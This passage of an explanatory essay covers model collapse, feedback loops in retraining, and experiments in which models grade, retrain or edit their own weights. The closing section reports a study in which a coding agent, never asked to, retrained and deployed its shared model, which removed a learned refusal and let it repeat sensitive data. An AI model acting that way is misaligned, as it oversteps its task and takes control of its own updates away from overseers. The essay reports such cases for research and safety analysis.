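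They also ran the loop with real training, using a small image model and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. An image-recognition program stood in for users. In each round, the model made 50,000 pictures, the team used the program's scores to select 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the program favoured planes, almost all the model's pictures showed planes after ten rounds. The test exaggerates how quickly this happens, because a picture that clearly showed a plane had about 148 times the appeal of one that clearly did not.

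In the next test, the program favoured any picture it could classify confidently, whatever the class. Some classes still crowded out others because they were easier for the program to recognise. A developer could accidentally cause the same problem by filtering for "quality" with software that assesses some subjects more confidently than others. When the team mixed one part selected pictures with two parts real ones, the ten classes stayed about equally common. The average score still rose for a while and then levelled off.

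Real pictures may help less if some users choose images maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes similar tests on CIFAR-10 in which simulated attackers manipulated the selection to push the model away from what users wanted. Without attackers, the model again drifted towards planes, the class its simulated users preferred. Adding real data pulled the attacked model back towards the real mix of pictures, but a limited amount was not enough to defend it.

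Ferbach and colleagues' model also assumes that all users share one set of appeal scores, whereas real users disagree. Midjourney lets people train a personal profile with their own ratings, which should preserve some variety between users. The company invited people to try their old profiles with V8.2, so a profile is probably stored separately from the model's weights. According to The Decoder, people who do not use a profile get defaults that generally reflect the combined preferences of Midjourney's users. I'd expect variety to shrink first in those defaults. Midjourney does not seem to have published any measurement of variety across its versions, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

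### Did ChatGPT's pictures turn yellow from training on themselves?

In spring 2025, many people noticed that ChatGPT's pictures had a yellow or sepia tint. A popular explanation was that OpenAI had been training the model on its own pictures, including the imitation Studio Ghibli cartoons widely shared on social media, and that the tint was an early sign of model collapse.

The dates make it unlikely that the yellow tint came from training on users' Ghibli imitations. OpenAI introduced the image generator in March 2025, a little more than a year before the launch covered in Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. Know Your Meme's *AI Art Becoming Yellow* traces the complaints to late March and early April 2025. The tint was therefore visible almost as soon as the public could use the model, before OpenAI could have collected users' pictures and trained the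 model on them. The Ghibli imitations came from a model that already had the tint, though they could have affected a later one.

A weaker version of the claim is possible, because OpenAI trained the model on "online images and text", which probably included pictures from older generators. It could also have used synthetic pictures that it never released. But other companies trained on the web too, and TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* describes the tint as specific to ChatGPT. The article may slightly overstate this, since Know Your Meme also records complaints about DALL-E and Midjourney.

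The tint has other plausible causes. TechRadar mentions old paintings and warm-toned pictures in the training data, without settling on either. People who rated pictures during preference training may also have liked warm light, which could produce the tint without the model learning from its own pictures. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the tint publicly.

Colour casts can have causes other than training. In *Edited images return with a slight pink color cast*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that edited pictures turned slightly pink after Google switched to a new model version. The cast was visible at high resolutions but barely visible at low ones, so the customer suspected the image-processing software. Google had not confirmed the cause in the post.

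Repeated editing can also make a fixed model look as if it is deteriorating. If a user keeps feeding a picture back in for another change, small errors can build up in it even though the model's weights stay the same. Midjourney addressed this in September 2026 by making targeted edits change only the selected part, so that people could edit a picture repeatedly without losing quality.

OpenAI could test whether self-training caused the tint by giving the same prompts to a series of saved checkpoints and measuring the average colour of the images. If self-training was the cause, the tint should deepen as models were trained on more images from earlier models. If the tint appeared suddenly during preference training, human taste would be a better explanation.

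## What mathematics says about repeated retraining

A yellow tint or a habit of flattery becomes much more worrying if it gets stronger with each version of a model. Whether that happens depends largely on how much a model affects the data used to train the next version. Hardt expresses this in a short equation that gives the conditions under which repeated retraining settles down.

### When retraining settles

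Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. The site gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, so people watch them for longer, and the next model learns from those inflated figures. But watch time also depends on how good the video is, which the model can't change. When the site retrains its model,

next model = (α × stable signal + β × current model) ÷ (1 + δ).

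"Model" here means the model's prediction. α is the strength of the stable signal, which is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality. β is the model's influence on its own data. δ is a penalty the developer can add in training to limit the predictions.

Suppose the stable signal is 1, α is 0.1 and the first model predicts 0. The table shows the prediction after different numbers of rounds.

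| Round | β = 0.9, δ = 0 | β = 1.1, δ = 0 | β = 1.1, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.59 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 5.73 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 116 | 0.99 |

With a β of 0.9, the prediction settles at 1. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 35% of it is left after ten rounds. With a β of 1.1 and no penalty, each round adds 10% more than the round before, and the prediction grows without limit. Adding a penalty of 0.2 makes the prediction settle at 1 instead, with 42% of the initial error left after ten rounds.

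Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by β ÷ (1 + δ), so the process settles when the size of β is below 1 + δ. β can also be negative, meaning that a prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a traffic app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it. With a β of −1.1 and no penalty (δ = 0), the predictions would swing between too high and too low by a growing amount.

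A process can settle at the wrong value. The resting point is α × stable signal ÷ (1 + δ − β), which happens to equal the stable signal in the examples above. With no penalty, the prediction would settle at 2 if β were 0.95 and at 10 if β were 0.99. Hardt's result is therefore more reassuring about rankings than about amounts, because the best video can still come first even if the site greatly overestimates how long people will watch it. A chatbot whose flattery settled at ten times the level that was good for people would still be unsatisfactory, even though it had stopped drifting.

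Nobody seems to have published a value of β for a chatbot. Hardt shows that, in theory, three successive versions are enough to calculate it. Suppose they score 10, 14 and 16 on a test of flattery. The second change is half the first, so the score should settle at 18. If they scored 10, 14 and 20 instead, the second change would be 50% bigger than the first, which would suggest runaway drift.

OpenAI could run such a test on its saved checkpoints of GPT-4o. But the estimate is reliable only if the stable signal and the model's influence stay the same throughout, and developers change many other things between versions. For example, Cursor's staff changed the loop itself when they corrected Composer's reward.

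### How much real text is enough?

Hardt applies the same idea to language models, which give a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the current model writes a share λ of each new training set and the rest is fresh, real text. (In the image experiments, λ stood for something else.) If data is unlimited and training is perfect, then

next probability = (1 − λ) × real probability + λ × current probability.

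If a share λ of the training data is synthetic, each round multiplies the error by λ, so a fraction λ^*t* of the initial error remains after *t* rounds. Suppose a word follows a certain phrase 30% of the time in real text, but the first model gives it a probability of 50%. If 90% of the training data is synthetic, about 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds, and the model gives the word a probability of 32.4%. Even a small share of real text can reduce a model's error, as long as every round includes some.

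The error can still disappear if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error eventually disappears because the sum of these fractions grows without limit. If the share halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, about 29% of the error never goes away.

This calculation assumes that developers discard old data each time. If they keep everything, errors fade much more slowly, because each new batch of real text is a smaller part of a growing pile. When every round adds *r* units of real text and *g* units of synthetic text, the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to

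*t*^(−*r* ÷ (*r* + *g*)).

Keeping old data steadies a model but also slows the correction of existing errors. Suppose each round adds a batch of data the same size as the original pile, and a tenth of each batch is real. About 77% of the error remains after 20 rounds, compared with 12% when each batch replaces the old data, and halving the error takes roughly 1,500 rounds.

If all the data is synthetic, λ is 1 and each new model is an exact copy of the one before it, however many times the developer retrains. Model collapse must therefore come from something the equation leaves out.

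### Why limited samples lose variety

Chance is the main thing it leaves out. A real training set is a limited sample, so it will lack some of what the previous model could produce.

The simplest example of repeated retraining uses a bell curve. In each round, 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve and a new curve is fitted to them. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so an uncorrected fit is, on average, a little too narrow. The curve's expected variance, a measure of spread, shrinks by 1% a round. About 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

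Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance, which keeps its expected value constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so random rises and falls compound into a loss. The average stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few rare runs before those collapse too.

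The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per round instead of 100, collapse would take about 10,000 times as many rounds.

Words disappear in a similar way. If a word appears once in the training text and the model learns its frequency exactly, there is a 37% chance that a text of the same length generated by the model will not contain it. A later model trained only on that text cannot recover the word. A word that appeared 100 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving ten rounds of retraining, according to Suresh and colleagues' formula. Unusual names and obscure facts are therefore at risk long before ordinary language is.

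Samples that grow fast enough can prevent the loss altogether, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues. If the sample in the bell-curve example doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall by more than about 2% in total. Training sets have grown quickly in practice, though they can't keep doing so forever. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

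### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Language models also have sources of error that the bell curve does not. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) lists two besides limited samples: a model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may not find the best weights. These errors can build up from one generation to the next.

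The team tested this with OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they divided into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and used it to produce another. The team ran each experiment five times.

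The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when later generations were trained without any of the original data. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed in for each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

The sample outputs look worse than these averages. Given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the original fine-tuned model continued with muddled architectural history. The ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. But OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on this task before any fine-tuning, so the later generations had still learned a good deal from synthetic text.

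The effect also seems to have levelled off. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked at the longer results in the 2023 version of the study. Perplexity, a measure of average error, first rose, then fell somewhat and settled at 12.5–50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced some text that was stranger than anything the first model would write.

### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

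In their harsher test, Shumailov and colleagues replaced all the training data every round. Developers don't do this, since older web data is still available when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared the effects of replacing the data and adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024).

The experiment used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. In each round, the researchers trained a new model from scratch and had it write a dataset as large as the original. The table gives the average penalty on unseen stories, where lower is better.

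| Model design and number of weights | First model | Fourth model, all data kept | Fourth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With replacement, the smallest model's penalty reached 2.91 by the tenth round, or 9.85 when the models strongly favoured their most probable words. Favouring typical pictures similarly speeds up the loss of variety in image generators. Shumailov and colleagues also had their model search for probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which may have made their results worse.

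The models that kept all the data improved slightly, but this is not evidence of runaway improvement, because by the fourth round they were training on four times as much text, for more steps. The team also tried replacing the old data with a larger synthetic dataset each time, to check whether the amount of data explained the whole difference. The smallest model's penalty still rose, to 2.18, so keeping the original stories mattered too.

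Although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, these still worked as a fixed outside source. But stories for young children contain few rare words or facts, so the experiment was a fairly easy test of whether a model can retain them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the first model's expected error 1. If each model learns only from the one before, every round adds the same amount of fresh error, so the error after *n* rounds is *n*. If all the data stays in, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total and adds 1/*n*² to the error. The total is

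1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is therefore 100 with replacement and 1.63 with everything kept. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic datasets gives 5.2, and that figure keeps rising slowly.

Statisticians already knew part of this. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), a 2020 paper had shown that fitting a model to another fitted model's output doubles the variance of the estimate, which matches the second round of replacement.

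Under this limit, error can still rise to as much as 64% above the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a developer worse off than training on real data alone. The limit may not hold for every kind of model. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a simple generator on pictures of faces, its error continued to rise slowly even though they kept all the data.

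### Why researchers still disagree

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They also find that using a larger model can worsen the effect, up to a point, and report that tests with GPT-2 support the theory.

The size of the effect matters here. In the simplest version of their theory, the error that remains however much data the developer adds is about

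(synthetic share)² × (mismatch between synthetic and real data).

If 1% of the training data is synthetic, the error that remains no matter how much data is added is one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would leave. More data does eventually stop helping, but perhaps only once the model is already very good. If the share is 50%, the remaining error is a quarter of the purely synthetic figure, which would be hard to ignore.

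Dohmatob and colleagues also hold the mismatch fixed. In Hardt's equation it shrinks every round, because continued training on real text corrects the model that produces the synthetic text. The results are compatible. Which is more relevant depends on whether a developer's synthetic data improves over time. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data that differs systematically from the test data, so their warning could also apply to some human writing.

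Much of the remaining argument is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, and the disappearance of rare data. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that keeping data avoids collapse. By the definition used here, the damage was serious but was not runaway drift.

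Schaeffer and colleagues expect leading models to lose some rare data but not to suffer a catastrophic loss of quality. They calculate that, in the simplest theory, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Their forecast is plausible, but Schaeffer is not a neutral judge, having also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues also dismiss one stability result because it assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's weights, and they knew of no leading model made that way. xAI has since made Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5, so that assumption now looks less far-fetched, at least for post-training.

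The largest experiment suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters as much as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion weights each. They trained some on web pages rephrased by another model, and others on textbook-style chapters it wrote from scratch.

Models trained only on rephrased pages did about as well as those trained on ordinary web pages. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text worked better than either alone, and with large amounts of data it reached the same penalty 5–10 times faster. Models trained only on the synthetic textbooks did notably worse. This may be because a rephrased page still contains what a person wrote.

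The results were less favourable to synthetic data as the models got bigger, so they may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round. Their experiment can show that synthetic data need not harm the next model, but not whether small harms would add up over ten generations.

Two papers from 2026 differ on how easily synthetic data causes collapse, but both treat real data as important. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that the outcome depends not only on repetition but also on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of the samples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and it also recommends keeping real data.

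Researchers still disagree about how much damage counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) calls a model collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. This standard is stricter than asking whether the error grows forever, and probably more useful to a developer deciding what to train on. But whether there is a runaway loop depends on whether the error keeps growing, and the evidence for unlimited growth comes mainly from experiments and theories that discard the real data.

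### Can the equations describe a model that gets smarter?

None of this mathematics describes growth in ability. When β is 1.1 and there is no penalty, the predicted watch time grows because the site acts on the prediction, but the model learns nothing new about videos. In the language-model version, the best possible outcome is a perfect match with real text, so the equation cannot represent a model that surpasses its source.

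Cunningham and colleagues' condition for runaway improvement also has a threshold, but it concerns how much improvements in AI speed up research, while β concerns how much a model affects its own data. A company could be far above one threshold and far below the other. Drift can still hinder improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* lists model collapse among the limits on self-improvement, along with models' unreliable judgement of their own work.

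The equations may not accurately describe even drift in the leading models. Hardt's stable signal must be independent of the model, but people may pick up phrases and tastes from chatbots and then write web pages that later models learn from. Hardt does allow the signal to change over time. If the feedback is weak enough, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining, but the model may follow the changing signal instead of settling.

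Hardt's language-model results also require every relevant context to keep appearing in the training data. A rare language or an obscure medical question could disappear from the data, and the equation would then guarantee nothing about how the model handled it.

The biggest difference is that leading developers don't only train models to imitate a mixture of texts. They also filter data and use reinforcement learning, which can add information that was in neither the real text nor the model's own output. If a proof checker accepts one of a model's attempts and rejects the other 99, training on the accepted one teaches the model something that copying all 100 would not. If outputs are selected by users' ratings instead, the model may learn to flatter users.

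## Experiments in which models retrain or edit themselves

A model can also grade its own answers and train on the ones it graded highly. No user or outside test then checks each version before the next is trained, so these experiments test fairly directly whether retraining can run away. In a few experiments from late 2026, a model edited weights directly, and in one, an agent retrained a model that nobody had asked it to change.

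### Two early self-training loops

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 3,200 answers that people had written and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one a score out of five. The software trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

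The self-training ran for two rounds. GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model also became a better grader. When it compared two answers, it agreed with people 78.7% of the time at the start, 80.4% after the first round and 81.7% after the second. This result matters most for the question of a runaway loop, because a better grader produces better training data for the next round. But both gains were slightly smaller in the second round, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic use.

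Some of the gain may have been stylistic, because the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds and longer answers tend to get higher marks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model's score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

Later researchers found the same limits. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a grader that stops improving also leads to reward hacking. One proposed remedy, meta-rewarding, has the model also grade its own grading. That could make the grader more consistent, but it adds no information from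 outside the model.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used an outside check in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their system, SEAL, gave a model with 7 billion weights a short passage and had it write out the passage's implications, much as a student makes notes. SEAL trained the model on the notes, then tested it on questions supplied with the passage, which the model could no longer see. It then restored the model to its state before the trial and trained it to write more notes like the ones that had worked. The skill that improved from round to round was therefore note-taking.

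A model trained on the passage alone answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Training it on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7% before it had practiced writing notes, and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice. Further rounds brought smaller gains. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

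People had also decided what sort of notes SEAL should write. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a similar model designed its own note-taking instructions. When the model could consult an archive of its earlier attempts, its instructions worked almost as well as the best ones written by people.

### A shop assistant that learned every night

Two rounds of training can't show what would happen over months. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a much longer loop with a very small model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. The model worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it had to find and buy a product that matched a customer's request.

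Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the software trained the model on those attempts, changing only a small set of extra weights. The model also took regular exams on 50 tasks it never trained on, and its score started at about 13 out of 100.

Kongsilp compared several judges. The table shows the average exam scores for three of them.

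| What decided which attempts became lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 365 (separate runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 | 61 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 | Not tested |
| The model's own judgement, after hearing the customer | 45 | 23 | 5 |

When the model judged itself, it learned quickly in the first week and then lost most of what it had gained. All nine self-judging runs that finished scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. In the year-long runs, the model that also received customer feedback peaked at 52 around day 6 and had fallen back to its starting level by day 14. It never recovered, and three of the five runs ended at 0. The one year-long run judged by true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week.

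Kongsilp also checked whether new lessons were overwriting old ones. Four arrangements of the extra weights, some designed to protect earlier learning, all led to a fall in the second week.

The successful runs do not show runaway improvement either, because the score stopped rising after about a week. The model had mostly learned to finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13 (0.19 × 67). After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of tasks, and the purchases scored 63 on average, for an overall score of about 62. The whole improvement came from buying more often, since the model's choice of products got slightly worse. Once it bought something in almost every task, it could gain little more by buying more often.

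### How failures became lessons

In the self-judging runs, 17–47% of the attempts the model learned from had actually failed. Kongsilp thinks this is one likely reason for the decline.

Such errors could compound. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones. If the model succeeds at 60% of its tasks, about 18% of its training examples are failures. If training on them lowers its success rate to 30%, the same judge produces training examples of which about 44% are failures, so the next decline may be larger.

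Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the run with the larger share always scored lower and 0 would mean no relationship.

Kongsilp points out that the figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Among the self-judging runs alone, the relationship was weak. In those runs, unlike in the true-outcome runs, the model also retried tasks it had judged as failures, and the software trained it on some of the results.

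Better evidence comes from the first night, when every run starts at about the same level. In 20 of the runs, the judge was a separate small model that read the customer's reaction. Kongsilp had trained and frozen this model beforehand, so the shop assistant could not change how it was judged. Seven of these runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one had never learned from anything.

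### Polite customers and invisible mistakes

In the runs that collapsed, the model had often learned from conversations that scored well because the customer was polite. In one, a simulated customer asked for loafers, received nothing, thanked the assistant and left. An early version of the separate judge gave this conversation full marks. Users' ratings misled ChatGPT's developers in a similar way.

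Kongsilp then built a new judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous one. Four of the five runs with the new judge scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs that learned from true outcomes.

But by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The cautious judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for true outcomes. Having too few lessons might explain the decline, but earlier runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp does not know the cause, but bad lessons are probably not the only thing that can degrade a model.

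A second set of experiments used simulated customer service for airlines and shops. The customers could not see whether the assistant had changed a booking or processed a refund, and they often thanked it for work it had not done. The judge correctly identified their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a model with 1.7 billion weights completed fell from 23% to 4%.

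Even accurate judging did not prevent all decline. When the same model learned from true outcomes, its overall score still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its successes were airline tasks, so it learned mostly from those. It got better at airline tasks and worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised. Correct feedback can cause this form of drift, though Kongsilp did only three such runs, and the exams were small.

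These experiments are good evidence that an unattended loop can ruin a small model, but much weaker evidence about commercial chatbots. The base model behind Grok 4.5 has about 2,500 times as many weights as the shop assistant, and a larger model may evaluate its own outputs more accurately. The customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop. A skill as simple as finishing a purchase may also be unusually easy to gain and lose.

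The loop also had no way to reject a bad update. The exams recorded the decline as it happened, but the software kept training from the latest weights. A developer could have stopped the damage by restoring the checkpoint from day 6. OpenAI, Keeta and Cursor all test models in some way between training and release, and Kongsilp's results show why that step matters.

### A model that edited its own weights

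In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how to change a model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the changes itself. They tested a version of the open model Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights on mathematics problems.

In each session, the model saw which of its practice answers were correct, and it wrote code to read and change its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal states. The software blocked the calculations that ordinary training relies on. In the main set of sessions, the software also tested each finished edit on practice problems that the model had not been able to use. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it.

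The model's main fault was that it often failed to finish. In one case, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. During an early session, it compared its internal states on answers that finished with its states on answers that did not, and found a direction in which they differed. It then weakened that direction slightly in one layer, using

new weights = *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*,

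where *W* is a table of weights and *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. If the layer's output had a component of 10 along *u*, the edit would reduce it to 9.5 and leave the rest alone. On 490 new problems, this raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The main set had eight sessions. The model withdrew in five of them and submitted an edit in three.

| Session | What the edit changed | Accuracy (57.2% before) | Answers that ran out of space (33.6% before) |
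|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One setting in 7 layers | 57.8% | Not given |
| 2 | One direction in the last layer | 61.3% | 28.8% |
| 8 | The same setting as in session 1, by a smaller amount, in 48 layers | 63.8% | 26.1% |

The gain in session 1 was small enough to be due to chance. The other two were not.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, so the gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues write that the model "only gets better" over the sessions, but this is because the three edits happened to come in order of increasing benefit. In the opposite order, accuracy would have gone from 63.8% to 61.3% to 57.8%. They leave further rounds, in which an edited model would edit itself again, to future research.

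The figures also suggest that the model did not become better at mathematics. Answers that ran out of space counted as wrong, so only finished answers could be correct. Before any edit, the model finished 66.4% of its answers, and 57.2% of all answers were correct, so about 86% of the finished answers were right. That proportion was still about 86% after the edits in sessions 2 and 8. The model finished more often, just as the shop assistant learned to complete more purchases. This helps users, but the possible gain is limited. If the model finished every answer and 86% were still correct, accuracy would stop at 86%. The real limit is probably lower, because the unfinished problems are probably harder than the rest.

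In another test, the team overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The model found the faulty part of the copy and limited the extreme values there. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image problems, which the model had not used in making the repair, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

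Fan and colleagues compare this to a robot fixing itself, but the undamaged model did the reasoning, and the repairs were made to a damaged copy. The model also changed more than it needed to. It edited 20 tables of weights, but accuracy reached 55.0% when the team applied only its change to the faulty one. A technique like this could be useful for maintenance, but here it restored a lost ability rather than adding a new one.

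Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model broke itself in its own tests and withdrew, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. This is plausible, and would mean the largest commercial models could be better at editing themselves. However, each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the team did not test any model with more than 27 billion weights.

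The researchers recommend that a person approve every new version a model makes of itself, after tests of both safety and task performance. Their own experiments did not include safety tests, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out.

### Stronger models editing weaker ones

The idea came from a blog post published two weeks earlier, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights and often got stuck repeating itself. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Astra traced the problem to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

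The smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of its answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Its score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21% to 62.3%, probably because it had been failing to finish those answers too.

Astra could not significantly improve the mathematical performance of another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single cause that a small edit could remove. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* likewise attributes the Qwen result mainly to fixing an existing fault. It also notes that the team published full logs of the experiments, so other researchers can check them.

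Several groups quickly followed up, with mixed results. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reproduced the main findings in three days, but concluded that the leading models had no natural understanding of weights. The models could write a small network for a task if they could first write an ordinary program for it. On recognising handwritten digits, where they had no such program to copy, the network Astra wrote did worse than a simple template-based method. The models had only a very limited ability to inspect small language models by reading their weights.

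Skianis and Likas (2026) reported more positive results in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They tested four leading models as editors of a weaker model on six small tasks. In most runs, the editor measured how a few examples in the prompt changed the weaker model's internal state, then wrote that change into its weights. The weaker model could then do the task without seeing the examples. The results were often as good as those of ordinary training, although one editor did worse. When the editors could not make up extra examples, only the strongest still matched ordinary training.

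*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on a wider range of 42 tasks. The best models could read small networks and write simple control programs as weights, but could not yet repair language models or reliably recognise when an edit was impossible. The best scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. Astra's large improvement to Qwen may still be compatible with these results, because a model that always gets stuck in the same way is probably much easier to repair than one with a less obvious fault.

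In all these studies, a strong model edited a much weaker one. That could make small models cheaper to fix, but it does not produce a model better than its editor.

### An agent that retrained its model without being told to

In the experiments above, researchers asked for the changes. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular studied whether an agent might make such changes without being asked.

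Irregular set up one open model to power both a user-facing application and the coding agent that maintained it. The company told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The instructions did not mention training.

The agent decided that the shared model was the cause. It retrained the model and deployed the new version, which powered both the application and any later copies of the agent. Of the five steps in a feedback loop, the agent had started the process, chosen the data, changed the weights and released the result.

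Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely if there was a clear way to fix the application itself. More capable models sometimes proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

An update like this can have effects well beyond the original problem. In Irregular's tests, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected everything that ran on the shared model. Irregular recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent may change a model, and requiring a separate evaluation and approval before anyone uses the updated model.

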